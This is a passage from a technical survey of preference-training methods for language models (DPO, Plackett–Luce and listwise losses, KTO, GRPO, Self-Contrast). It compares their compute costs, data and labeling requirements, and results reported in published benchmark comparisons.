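A list of answers takes more computation per prompt than a single pair, but less than processing all the list's pairs separately. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so a program that treats each pair separately has to process 56 answers. A program that keeps the list together processes only eight and can still compute DPO's loss on every pair. This saving comes from organizing the data in lists, so it applies equally to DPO on all pairs and LiPO-λ.

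Usually, however, the model processes the prompt again for every answer. *Supercharging Olmo-core* describes this duplication for DPO, and it gets worse as lists grow. With a 400-token post and eight 50-token summaries, the model processes 3,600 tokens, compared with 800 if it processed the post only once.

### The cost of generating answers

On-policy methods spend much of their time generating answers. During training, a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, but it has to generate a new answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory, which take up 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Generating many answers together lets them share each read, but *SortedRL* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth remains the main limit. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation can take 70% of the computing resources.

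Other measurements of generation's share of training time vary with the length of the answers. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that generation took between 58% and 71% of each training step for Qwen2.5-7B, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured 65% to 72%. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning, and cited earlier figures of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. Scoring finished answers with a reward model takes much less time because it needs only one forward pass, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls that time negligible.

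A few long answers can delay the whole batch. In one step that *EfficientRollout* measured with a Llama model, 99% of the answers were finished after about 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. About three quarters of the generation time was spent waiting for the last 1%.

Speculative decoding can speed up generation without changing the training method. A fast drafting component proposes several tokens, and the policy checks them together. In the speculative decoding experiments above, generation was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and whole training steps were 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, with no visible effect on accuracy during training.

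GRPO needs no memory for a value model, but it may need to generate more answers than PPO to learn equally well. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks by running commands on a computer, where generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

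PPO's advantage with small batches may be smaller elsewhere, because its value model could see the grading tests and the computer's target state, which the policy could not. Each setup also had only one training run. But the result shows that a method that keeps fewer models in memory can need more compute.

### Costs before training

Offline methods don't generate answers during training, so they need about as much compute as SFT, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes for DPO. Someone still has to produce and label the answers, and published training times often leave out this work.

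RRHF took 4 to 6 hours to train on eight A100 GPUs. Generating four answers per prompt beforehand took another 4 to 6 hours, for a total of 8 to 12 hours, excluding scoring. Online sampling took about 30 hours, so working offline saved more than half the time. One likely reason is that offline training made three passes over the same answers, while online sampling kept generating new ones.

Duan and colleagues report that D2O takes about an hour and a half to train on eight A100s, compared with four hours for DPO on all the human pairs. The D2O time excludes most of the work of generating 154,176 answers, and they list the computation needed to sample and process these answers as a limitation.

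LiPO moves even more work out of training. Training the policy took about a day on 32 of Google's TPU-v3 chips. The reward model that labeled the lists beforehand was about 14 times as large as the policy, so each of its forward passes took about 14 times as much computation. If the texts are of similar length, the 28 comparisons for one list take about as much computation as 400 forward passes of the policy, while a training pass on that list takes as much as 32. By this rough count, labeling took more than twelve times as much computation as one pass of training. A reward model that scores each answer separately would need eight forward passes per list instead of 28.

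The reward model also has to fit in memory while it labels the answers. Its 11 billion parameters take 22 GB in 16-bit form, more than the 12.3 GB needed to train LiPO's small policy at 16 bytes per parameter. Removing a reward model from the training stage therefore lowers that stage's peak memory use, but not necessarily the whole project's. A verifier replaces the reward model entirely, but only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

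Preparing training data can take a lot of computing, as published figures for Olmo 3 show. For the 32-billion-parameter version, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO took about 18 hours, including tests of several learning rates, with 64 GPUs for each run. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the developers later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generating synthetic data for SFT and DPO and filtering prompts for reinforcement learning took about 4.9 million GPU-hours, about 43 times as many as the 21-day extension, although on older and slower chips. That total covers the whole model family and isn't broken down by training method, so it doesn't show DPO's share.

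Offline data can still save money because developers can reuse it. A team can try another learning rate or loss on the same answers and labels, while PPO and GRPO must generate new answers for every run. The saving is largest for teams that train many times on the same data or download a public dataset such as UltraFeedback. A team that generates and labels a new dataset for a single run mostly just pays for that work before training instead of during it.

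## Data requirements compared

All of these methods need prompts and judgments of answers. They use different kinds of judgments, which vary in how long they take to make and how reliable they are.

### What one training example contains

| Method | Minimum contents of one example |
|---|---|
| RRHF, PRO, PL-DPO, f-RPO | Prompt and several answers, ordered from best to worst |
| LiPO-λ, OPO, DRPO | Prompt and several answers with numerical scores |
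| RCPO | Prompt and several answers, with the best one or the top few marked |
| DPO, CPO | Prompt, better answer, worse answer |
| KTO, PMPO | Prompt and one answer marked good or bad |
| D2O | Prompt and one bad answer (the model writes the others) |
| NPO | Prompt and one unwanted answer |
| RLOO, GRPO, NSR | Prompt and a verifier or reward model |

Developers can turn richer labels into simpler ones, but not the reverse. A ranking of four answers can be split into six pairs for DPO, or into four examples for KTO by labelling the top two good and the bottom two bad. But if two answers each have only a thumbs-up, developers can't tell from the labels which is better. A team with rankings can therefore use almost any method in the table, while a team with only bad answers has to choose among D2O, NPO and the reject-only version of PMPO.

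### How much a ranking is worth

Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a full ranking carries up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information, while a choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit. A person ranking four answers reads five texts, including the prompt, compared with three for a pair. If all the texts are equally long, the person reads, at best, about 1.1 texts per bit for the ranking and 3 for the pair.

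The six pairs carry less than 6 bits of information because some follow from others. If the ranking is consistent, preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. The pairs also share answers, so misjudging one answer can put three of the six pairs in the wrong order.

These figures are maximums that assume every order is equally likely beforehand and labelers make no mistakes. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If they had a shared preference and made independent errors at the same rate, each would be right about 84% of the time, and a comparison would provide only about 0.36 bits.

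Labels are probably least reliable in the middle of a list, because people find it easier to pick out the best and worst items than to order the rest. Marking only the best and worst of four answers settles five of the six pairs and gives up to 3.6 bits of information. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared such marks with numerical ratings of how positive or negative words and phrases are. The marks reached the same reliability with about 30% as many annotations. However, words and phrases take much less time to read than chatbot answers, and the paper didn't compare the marks with full rankings.

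Survey researchers have also found that people seem to rank their less preferred options less consistently. Yan and Yoo (2014) point out that the same pattern can appear when the statistical model's assumptions about the random part of people's choices are wrong. That model, the rank-ordered logit, is the Plackett–Luce model under another name. If PL-DPO fits the lower ranks badly, the cause may therefore be the model's assumptions rather than inconsistent labeling.

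Scores could show how much better one response is than another, but some evidence suggests they add little information. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, analyzed a dataset with preferences, scores and written comments. Binary preferences contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference. This test favors binary labels because its target is itself a preference, so the result doesn't show whether LiPO-λ can make good use of scores.

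### How researchers collected their lists

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. To speed up the work, they had the contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt instead of comparing two. The reward model's 33,000 training prompts therefore gave between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Much of the disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers seems to come from the task itself, so more careful selection might not have raised agreement much. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, and researchers labeling summaries in an earlier project agreed on 73%. To save money, most InstructGPT comparisons were given to only one labeler, so usually no second label could correct a mistake.

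*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies, rated messages and ranked competing replies. Where rankings conflicted, the OpenAssistant team merged them with a variant of Tideman's voting method, which accepts the clearest majority preferences first and drops later ones that would contradict them. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, but it is small for listwise training. When the LiPO team kept only English prompts with exactly three ranked replies, about 2,600 training prompts remained.

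According to the 2026 survey, few other public datasets keep ranked lists. Most of the later listwise experiments used AI labels, usually from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). For each of its 63,967 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers together, which was meant to keep its scoring consistent across the list.

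A reward model trained only on these scores correctly predicted 66.8% of human preferences, averaged over four datasets. This is close to the 69.6% that InstructGPT's reward model achieved on new labelers, although the tasks were different.

An AI model can rank the same answers differently when it repeats the task. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the answers each time. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers came first all five times, and only 20.2% of the bottom-ranked ones always came last. The answers came from strong models, so many of them were probably close in quality.

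Devine then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Training on only the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings worked as well as or better than training on all of them in five of six languages. This reduced the training data, but it took 13,570 rankings to get 1,350 examples. The robust Plackett–Luce loss avoids the extra rankings by allowing for wrong rankings during training.

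Long lists also become expensive if a labeler or model compares every pair, as the reward model did for LiPO.

| Answers in the list | All pairs | Merge sort, at most | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 49 | 16 |

Comparing every pair of answers takes roughly four times as many comparisons when a long list doubles in length. Merge sort needs fewer because it skips comparisons whose result follows from earlier ones, but the skipped comparisons are useful when the labeler makes mistakes. LiPO averages each label over the whole list, so one wrong comparison changes it only slightly, whereas the same mistake in a sort can move an answer several places. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating LiPO's labels from only some of the comparisons.

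### Single ratings and the people who give them

Public figures on the cost of each kind of label are hard to find, so time is a better guide. In surveys, people take about three times as long to answer a ranking question as a rating question. A thumbs-down from a chatbot user costs the developer even less than a rating, because the user has already written the prompt and read the answer without being paid.

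A good-or-bad mark carries at most 1 bit of information, and less if one kind is much more common. If 90% of the marks are "good", the average mark carries 0.47 bits.

Single ratings also depend on each person's standards. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected judgments of aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Annotators agreed more when they compared two items. A strict rater and a lenient rater can prefer the same answer, but the strict one may give it a thumbs-down and the lenient one a thumbs-up. KTO would use both labels without adjusting for the raters' different standards.

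*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) offers less support for comparisons. Two annotators chose the same answer 72.1% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers did. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.42 for these choices and 0.57 for single grades, on scales where 1 is perfect. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that grading was less reliable. Averaging a panel's grades raised reliability to 0.80, but a developer can't average grades when only one person reads each chatbot answer.

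People who choose to give feedback may also differ from other users. OpenAssistant's volunteers are the closest public example, although they were project contributors, not ordinary chatbot users. A small number of them supplied a large share of the data, and the 270 who answered a survey were overwhelmingly men. The project awarded points and ran leaderboards, which may have attracted a particular kind of contributor.

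Choices from even a representative group of raters can mislead a model if some raters have stronger preferences than others. Suppose six people prefer answer A by 1 point each, and four prefer B by 3 points each. A wins the vote 6 to 4, but B is better on average by 0.6 points. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that anonymous choices alone can't reveal this average, however many a developer collects.

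The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In simulations and in data on choices between earlier and later rewards, this recovered the average much better than the choices did. The method would be harder to apply to chatbot answers because people spend much of the response time reading.

### Self-Contrast: many generated negatives for one good answer

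A developer who has good answers but no rejected ones can have the model write the rejected ones. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) assume that good answers to a prompt resemble one another while bad ones vary widely. Their method, Self-Contrast, takes the SFT answer as the preferred one and has the SFT model write 32 or 64 others. An embedding model turns the answers into vectors so that a program can measure their similarity. The method discards the answers closest to the preferred one, because they may be good too, and then runs DPO on the preferred answer paired with up to 16 of the rest.

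A theorem in the paper describes how far this can go. It treats the gradient from a few examples as a noisy estimate of the gradient from unlimited data. Call the variance that comes from the good answers V_good and the variance that comes from the bad ones V_bad. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the estimate is

(V_good + V_bad) / l for l ordinary pairs

V_good + V_bad / m for one good answer and m bad ones

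Adding bad answers shrinks only the second term of the second formula. One good answer can therefore never do better than 1/(1 − λ) pairs, where λ = V_bad / (V_good + V_bad). If V_bad is four times V_good, λ is 0.8 and the limit is five pairs. It takes 3 negatives to match two pairs, 6 to match three and 16 to match four, and no number of negatives is enough to match five. (One inequality in the printed proof has its sign reversed, but the final formula is correct.)

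The theorem treats the negatives as independent samples. In practice they are all responses to the same prompt, so they can't provide the variety of prompts that new preference data would.

Liu, Song and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on three datasets. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the win rate is the share of Mistral's replies that a reward model rated above the dataset's preferred replies.

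| Training | Nectar, MT-Bench | UltraChat, MT-Bench | Helpful and Harmless, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.78 | 5.90 | 40.02 |
| DPO on labeled pairs | 7.22 | 6.64 | 80.74 |
| DPO, one unfiltered self-written negative | 7.06 | 6.55 | 78.53 |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 7.28 | 6.75 | 82.26 |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 7.39 | 6.88 | 83.72 |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 7.41 | 6.87 | 85.45 |

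Increasing the number of negatives from 8 to 16 barely changed MT-Bench scores, as the theorem would predict near its limit, though the win rate in the last column kept rising. Liu, Song and colleagues also trained DPO on more labeled pairs from Nectar, and Self-Contrast remained competitive with DPO trained on about three times as many preference labels.

The Self-Contrast paper calls its method "feedback-free", which is only partly true of its tests on Nectar and the Helpful and Harmless data. The method needed no labels for rejected answers, but the good answers had already been chosen using feedback. Those from Nectar were the ones GPT-4 had ranked first out of seven, and those from the Helpful and Harmless data were the replies that people preferred.

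### Why bad answers can teach so little

A developer can easily produce bad answers by deleting words from good ones or sampling from a weak model. But eliminating an answer that the trained model would write once in a million attempts changes only one output in a million. Training on such an answer helps only if the model also learns to avoid mistakes it does make, and the squeezing effect described earlier can make the model worse. CPO lost most of its benefit when scrambled translations replaced the real rejected ones.

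Self-Contrast had the same problem when its filter was too strict. Keeping only the 1/16 of answers least similar to the preferred one made the negatives more reliably bad, but the trained model was worse than when a quarter were kept. Many of the answers in the smaller set were irrelevant to the prompt or too easy to tell from the preferred one.

Answers that the current model writes itself have an advantage as training data because they contain its actual mistakes. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) questions whether such answers are always best for DPO. It argues that a limited dataset works well when it represents the full range of possible answers well, and a model's own samples may cover only a narrow part of that range.

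*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends training on pairs that are hard for the model to tell apart, because they produce larger gradients. Devine's results suggest that these pairs may also have the least reliable labels, because a judge is likely to rank answers of similar quality differently each time.

### How many examples are enough

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how small a preference dataset can be. Mistral-7B generated 54,236 candidate answers, and AI evaluators judged their helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. The method kept only the 1,871 answers (3.45%) that the evaluators agreed were clearly good or clearly bad. A model trained on these with KTO scored 7.50 on MT-Bench and had a length-controlled win rate of 95.5% against text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model that is now easy to beat.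 Building the dataset still required judging about 29 candidates for every answer kept.

Choosing in advance which answers to label could avoid this waste, but it is difficult to do well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection, which looks for the most informative pairs, had little advantage over random selection in online DPO with recent models.

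## How the methods perform against each other

When researchers train several methods on the same model and data and tune each one properly, most of the advantages reported in the original papers shrink or disappear. The two most careful comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, deal mainly with pairwise losses, so most of the evidence on methods that use ranked lists still comes from developers of competing methods.

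### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven other losses that train on a fixed set of preference pairs. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then checked the results on Mistral-7B and, for mathematics, on Qwen 2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the main tests, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. After this tuning, the other seven losses did about as well as DPO or worse.

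Whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered most. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. A pointwise loss raises the good answer's score and lowers the bad one's separately. If something about a prompt shifts both scores by the same amount, the shift cancels in a pairwise loss but not in a pointwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the differences in performance to such prompt-specific biases. The differences appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

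KTO was not among the eight losses, but APO-Zero was, and it is equivalent to KTO with the reference point fixed at zero and the two weights equal. The total-variation version of f-RPO also reduces to APO-Zero, apart from a constant factor, when a list has two answers. This is a reason to be cautious about f-RPO's large lead over PL-DPO, since the f-RPO experiments used the same learning rate and β for every loss. But Gorbatovski and colleagues excluded listwise training, so a pointwise loss may still work better on lists than on pairs.

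In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) carried out about 240 training runs in a single codebase, changing only the loss. Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems answered correctly. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair.

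| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.16 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 |
| GRPO, best of three variants | 58.00 | – |

The order almost reverses between the two model sizes. SimPO goes from last to first, and KTO goes from 2 points ahead of DPO to nearly 4 behind. The format of the answers probably explains much of this reversal, which Li attributes to model size. These scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under a looser rule, SimPO's 7B score falls by 4.9 points and SFT's rises by 3.9, which reduces SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

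Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 DPO variants, including KTO and CPO. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. With five runs per method, a test this strict can miss a real difference of several points, so the result doesn't show that the methods perform equally well.

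The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, which the settings may partly explain. Li lists β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, with no separate β for SimPO, whereas SimPO's developers recommend a β between 2 and 2.5. With β at 0.1, reaching the margin would require the preferred answer's tokens to be, on average, about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. But the settings can't be the whole explanation if SimPO came first at 7B with the same ones.

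The choice of method also mattered much less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models were within half a point of one another. GRPO's lead depended on the variant used. Two other variants scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K, well below DPO, so sampling fresh answers during training doesn't guarantee a good result.

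### The comparisons from 2024

Before these studies, the most widely used comparison was the one SimPO's developers published with the method in 2024. They trained every method on pairs with prompts from UltraFeedback and tuned both SimPO and the baselines. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. SLiC-HF is the original version of SLiC, which uses no reference model and includes an SFT term.

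| Method | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.2 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| RRHF | 12.1 | 31.3 | 11.6 | 25.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 12.3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 24.1 |
| CPO | 10.8 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 33.1 | 13.1 | 24.5 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 44.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |

DPO beat RRHF, CPO and KTO in all four columns. The data didn't suit RRHF, which had only two answers per prompt to rank, or KTO, whose advantage is that it doesn't need pairs. CPO was designed for translation. The table therefore shows only that these methods are poor replacements for DPO when pairs are available.

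*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) contains a rare independent test of PRO. The test used Llama-2-7B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. A reward model not used in training scored the answers, and GPT-4 compared them with the SFT model's.

| Method | Average reward | Wins against SFT (%) | Losses against SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29 | 34 |
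| PRO | 0.529 | 34 | 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 16 |
| DPO, repeated on new samples | 0.678 | 54 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 13 |

Neither RRHF nor PRO improved on SFT. This dataset also has two answers per prompt, so the result may not hold for longer lists. However, PRO's developers had reported a 6.5-point gain over SFT on the same kind of pairs.

GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of direct comparisons here and DPO's in 30%. The gap was much larger on competitive programming. On CodeContests, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments of code.

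In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with each method on each of five datasets, and PPO led by an average of 0.7 points over 11 benchmarks. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came entirely from one dataset, made up of votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. With that dataset, PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO scored 67.3. DPO was slightly safer on three of the other four datasets.

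The choice of data made more difference than the choice between PPO and DPO. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, and the best results came from UltraFeedback with its separate ratings for each quality. Similarly, in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a DPO dataset selected by reward and quality from several public ones gave better results than larger individual datasets.

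### Does a Plackett–Luce loss beat pairwise training?

The PRO paper reported gains from training on whole rankings, the LiPO paper found none, and the f-RPO paper found a small gain. The comparisons differ in so many ways that their results hardly contradict one another.

Song and colleagues' comparison of PRO with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking loss, because PRO also changes the score and adds an SFT term and temperatures. On lists of three, PRO beat DPO only when ChatGPT wrote the extra answer. The SFT term benefits directly from a better top answer, so PRO's lead may come more from imitation than from ranking.

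The next table lists fairer tests, which change only the loss and keep the implicit reward and the data fixed. The figures are win rates in percent, except in the last row. Zhao and colleagues' figure is an average over two reward models and two benchmarks, and Tang and Feng's is length-controlled.

| Comparison | Data | Judge or measure | DPO on all pairs | PL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, T5 770M, summaries | 8 answers | PaLM 2 | 67.09 | 67.13 |
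| Same, dialogue | 8 answers | PaLM 2 | 44.80 | 43.25 |
| Same, T5 11B, summaries | 8 answers | PaLM 2 | 82.38 | 81.96 |
| Same, T5 11B, dialogue | 8 answers | PaLM 2 | 68.81 | 68.84 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen1.5 1.8B | 8 answers | GPT-4 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 8 answers | Four tests | 78.25 | 79.35 |
| Tang and Feng, Llama-3-8B | Top two of 5 | GPT-4.1-mini | 33.0 | 40.1 |
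| Haldar and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 5 answers | Rank correlation | 0.448 | 0.453 |

Most of the differences are tiny, and each method is sometimes ahead. This may be because Plackett–Luce and DPO on all pairs begin as nearly the same method. At the start of training, Plackett–Luce pushes the scores of four ranked answers by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, while DPO on all six pairs pushes them by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The two sets of pushes point in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). DPO's are larger overall, but optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor. The losses diverge later, as the scores change.

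Tang and Feng's result is the exception. Their DPO run on all pairs also did much worse than their DPO run on one pair per prompt, which reached 41.2%. The 7-point gap may therefore reflect a problem with the all-pairs run more than a strength of Plackett–Luce. One possible problem is overfitting, because each answer appears in several pairs, which caused InstructGPT's reward model to overfit.

Haldar and colleagues gave both losses the same number of comparisons per update, but a program that handles each pair separately processes four times as many answers. PL-DPO's small lead in rank correlation was clear for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but was about the size of the standard errors for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rank correlation measures how well the policy orders answers written by other models, whereas LiPO's win rates are based on answers the policy writes itself.

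On this evidence, the Plackett–Luce loss performs about as well as DPO trained on all pairs, so a team that already has rankings could reasonably use either. The larger gains in earlier sections came from having more answers per prompt or from weighting them differently.

### Ranking accuracy and the quality of answers

Rank correlation would be a good substitute for win rate if models that order answers well also wrote good ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested how well preference-trained models order answers. They counted a pair as correctly ranked if the model gave the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets, most models trained with DPO or RLHF, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

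On one dataset with several human votes per pair, four such models scored 53% to 54% when probabilities were averaged over length and 40% to 42% when they were not. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability and helps explain the scores below 50%. Human disagreement can't explain the rest of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues calculated the score a policy would get if it optimized the training objective perfectly on the true preferences, and for three of the four models the typical score was 97% or higher.

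The reference model is a large part of the problem. DPO rewards a change in relative probability, so if the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer, the loss can fall a long way before the order changes. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus that for the preferred one. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

L_DPO ≤ −log σ(βc)

In the example used to introduce DPO, the log-probabilities were −40 and −38, so c is 2. With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.60, which is easy. If c were 30, which is plausible for long answers, the loss would have to fall below 0.05. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had been corrected when the validation loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

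PL-DPO and LiPO-λ use the same implicit reward, so they should have the same difficulty, although Chen and colleagues tested no listwise methods. RRHF and PRO avoid this difficulty by training the probabilities directly, and RRHF ordered more pairs correctly in its developers' tests. But neither method produced better answers than SFT in the outside test above.

A model's ranking accuracy can improve while its writing gets worse. As DPO training moved Pythia away from its starting point, ranking accuracy and win rate first rose together, then win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the scores too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The experiment used one dataset, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers, so the turning point may differ for other models. Still, a paper that reports only better rank correlation hasn't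 shown that its model is more useful.

### Tuning, judges and small samples

Researchers usually know their own method best and put the most work into it, which can leave the baselines much weaker than they could be. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, PPO with a small batch size lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model, PPO reached 44.4%. In PRO's own experiments, RLHF gained only 0.1 points over SFT on the original pairs, so the RLHF baseline was probably far from its best, and PRO's win over it is weak evidence that PRO is the better method.

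Preparation of the data can matter as much. The same study trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness:

| Preparation, each step added to the last | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 55.4 |
| First run SFT on safe answers | 71.8 |
| Remove pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8 |
| Remove pairs with two safe answers | 95.8 |

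The loss is the same in every row. The last step made the model less helpful, though, and PPO reached 99.5% with much better helpfulness. These figures also bear on D2O, which discards all preferred answers, partly because some pairs contain two unsafe answers. Removing only those pairs is simpler, but the strongest DPO baseline on human pairs in D2O's tests still included them.

Several listwise studies evaluated their models with the same reward model that had labeled the training lists, and LiPO-λ's win rates were much lower under a separate judge. The rank correlations reported for f-RPO also measure agreement with the labeling model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that model's quirks.

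Language models used as judges also tend to favor long answers. On Arena-Hard, which was not corrected for length in these tests, the instruct version of Mistral-7B scored 22.6% with CPO, higher than even the 21.0% with SimPO, but CPO's answers were about 50% longer. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO led DPO by 3.9 points before the correction for length and trailed it by 3.0 points after.

Human evaluations could settle such cases, but they are few and small. In PRO's human evaluation, every percentage for the four subsets is a multiple of five, which suggests that each subset had 20 prompts. If so, PRO won 18 comparisons, lost 17 and tied 45. LiPO's human evaluation of summaries was larger, with 50 raters, but its clearest result was for a model with only 770 million parameters.

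Safety tests are narrower still, because D2O's main results and the table above both rely on closely related data and on evaluation models derived from the same labels. These results don't show how the methods would handle subtler harms, such as bad medical advice, or users who try to get around a refusal. Training data can also change safety more than most methods do. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, Tülu 2's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1 after DPO on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, probably because those voters tended to prefer more toxic answers.

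### Use in published training recipes

*When Data is the Algorithm* describes DPO as the most widely adopted method for preference training. The open recipes discussed earlier are consistent with this, since Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were all trained on pairs. None of these recipes trains the policy on full rankings, although a labeler may have scored several answers before the developers chose a pair.

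DeepSeek's GRPO is the clear exception among the methods covered here, since developers commonly use it to train models to reason. Current training therefore does use wrong answers, but alongside right ones, as is also the case with PMPO in Dreamer 4.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full training recipes for their strongest models, so they may use listwise losses without anyone outside knowing. Ivison and colleagues list ChatGPT and Claude among the models trained on preference feedback, but that doesn't identify the current loss, the labels or the number of answers per prompt. Limited disclosure also affects research such as the SimPO comparison, whose instruct models had already been through training that their developers hadn't fully described. The gains reported for those models therefore come on top of an unknown amount of earlier preference training.

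### Tests of each method

The last table brings together the tests described so far. A dash means that none of them was an outside test of that method. Only KTO has results for models above 13 billion parameters.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Main judge or measure | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 8B | Reward model, people | Below DPO; no better than SFT in one test |
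| PRO | 7B | Separate reward model, GPT-4, people | No better than SFT |
| PL-DPO | 11B | PaLM 2, GPT-4, people | Usually level with DPO on all pairs |
| LiPO-λ | 11B | Reward model, PaLM 2, people | Ahead of DPO in most tests, by varying amounts |
| OPO | 8B | Reward models, GPT-4, people | – |
| DRPO | 7B | GPT-4 | – |
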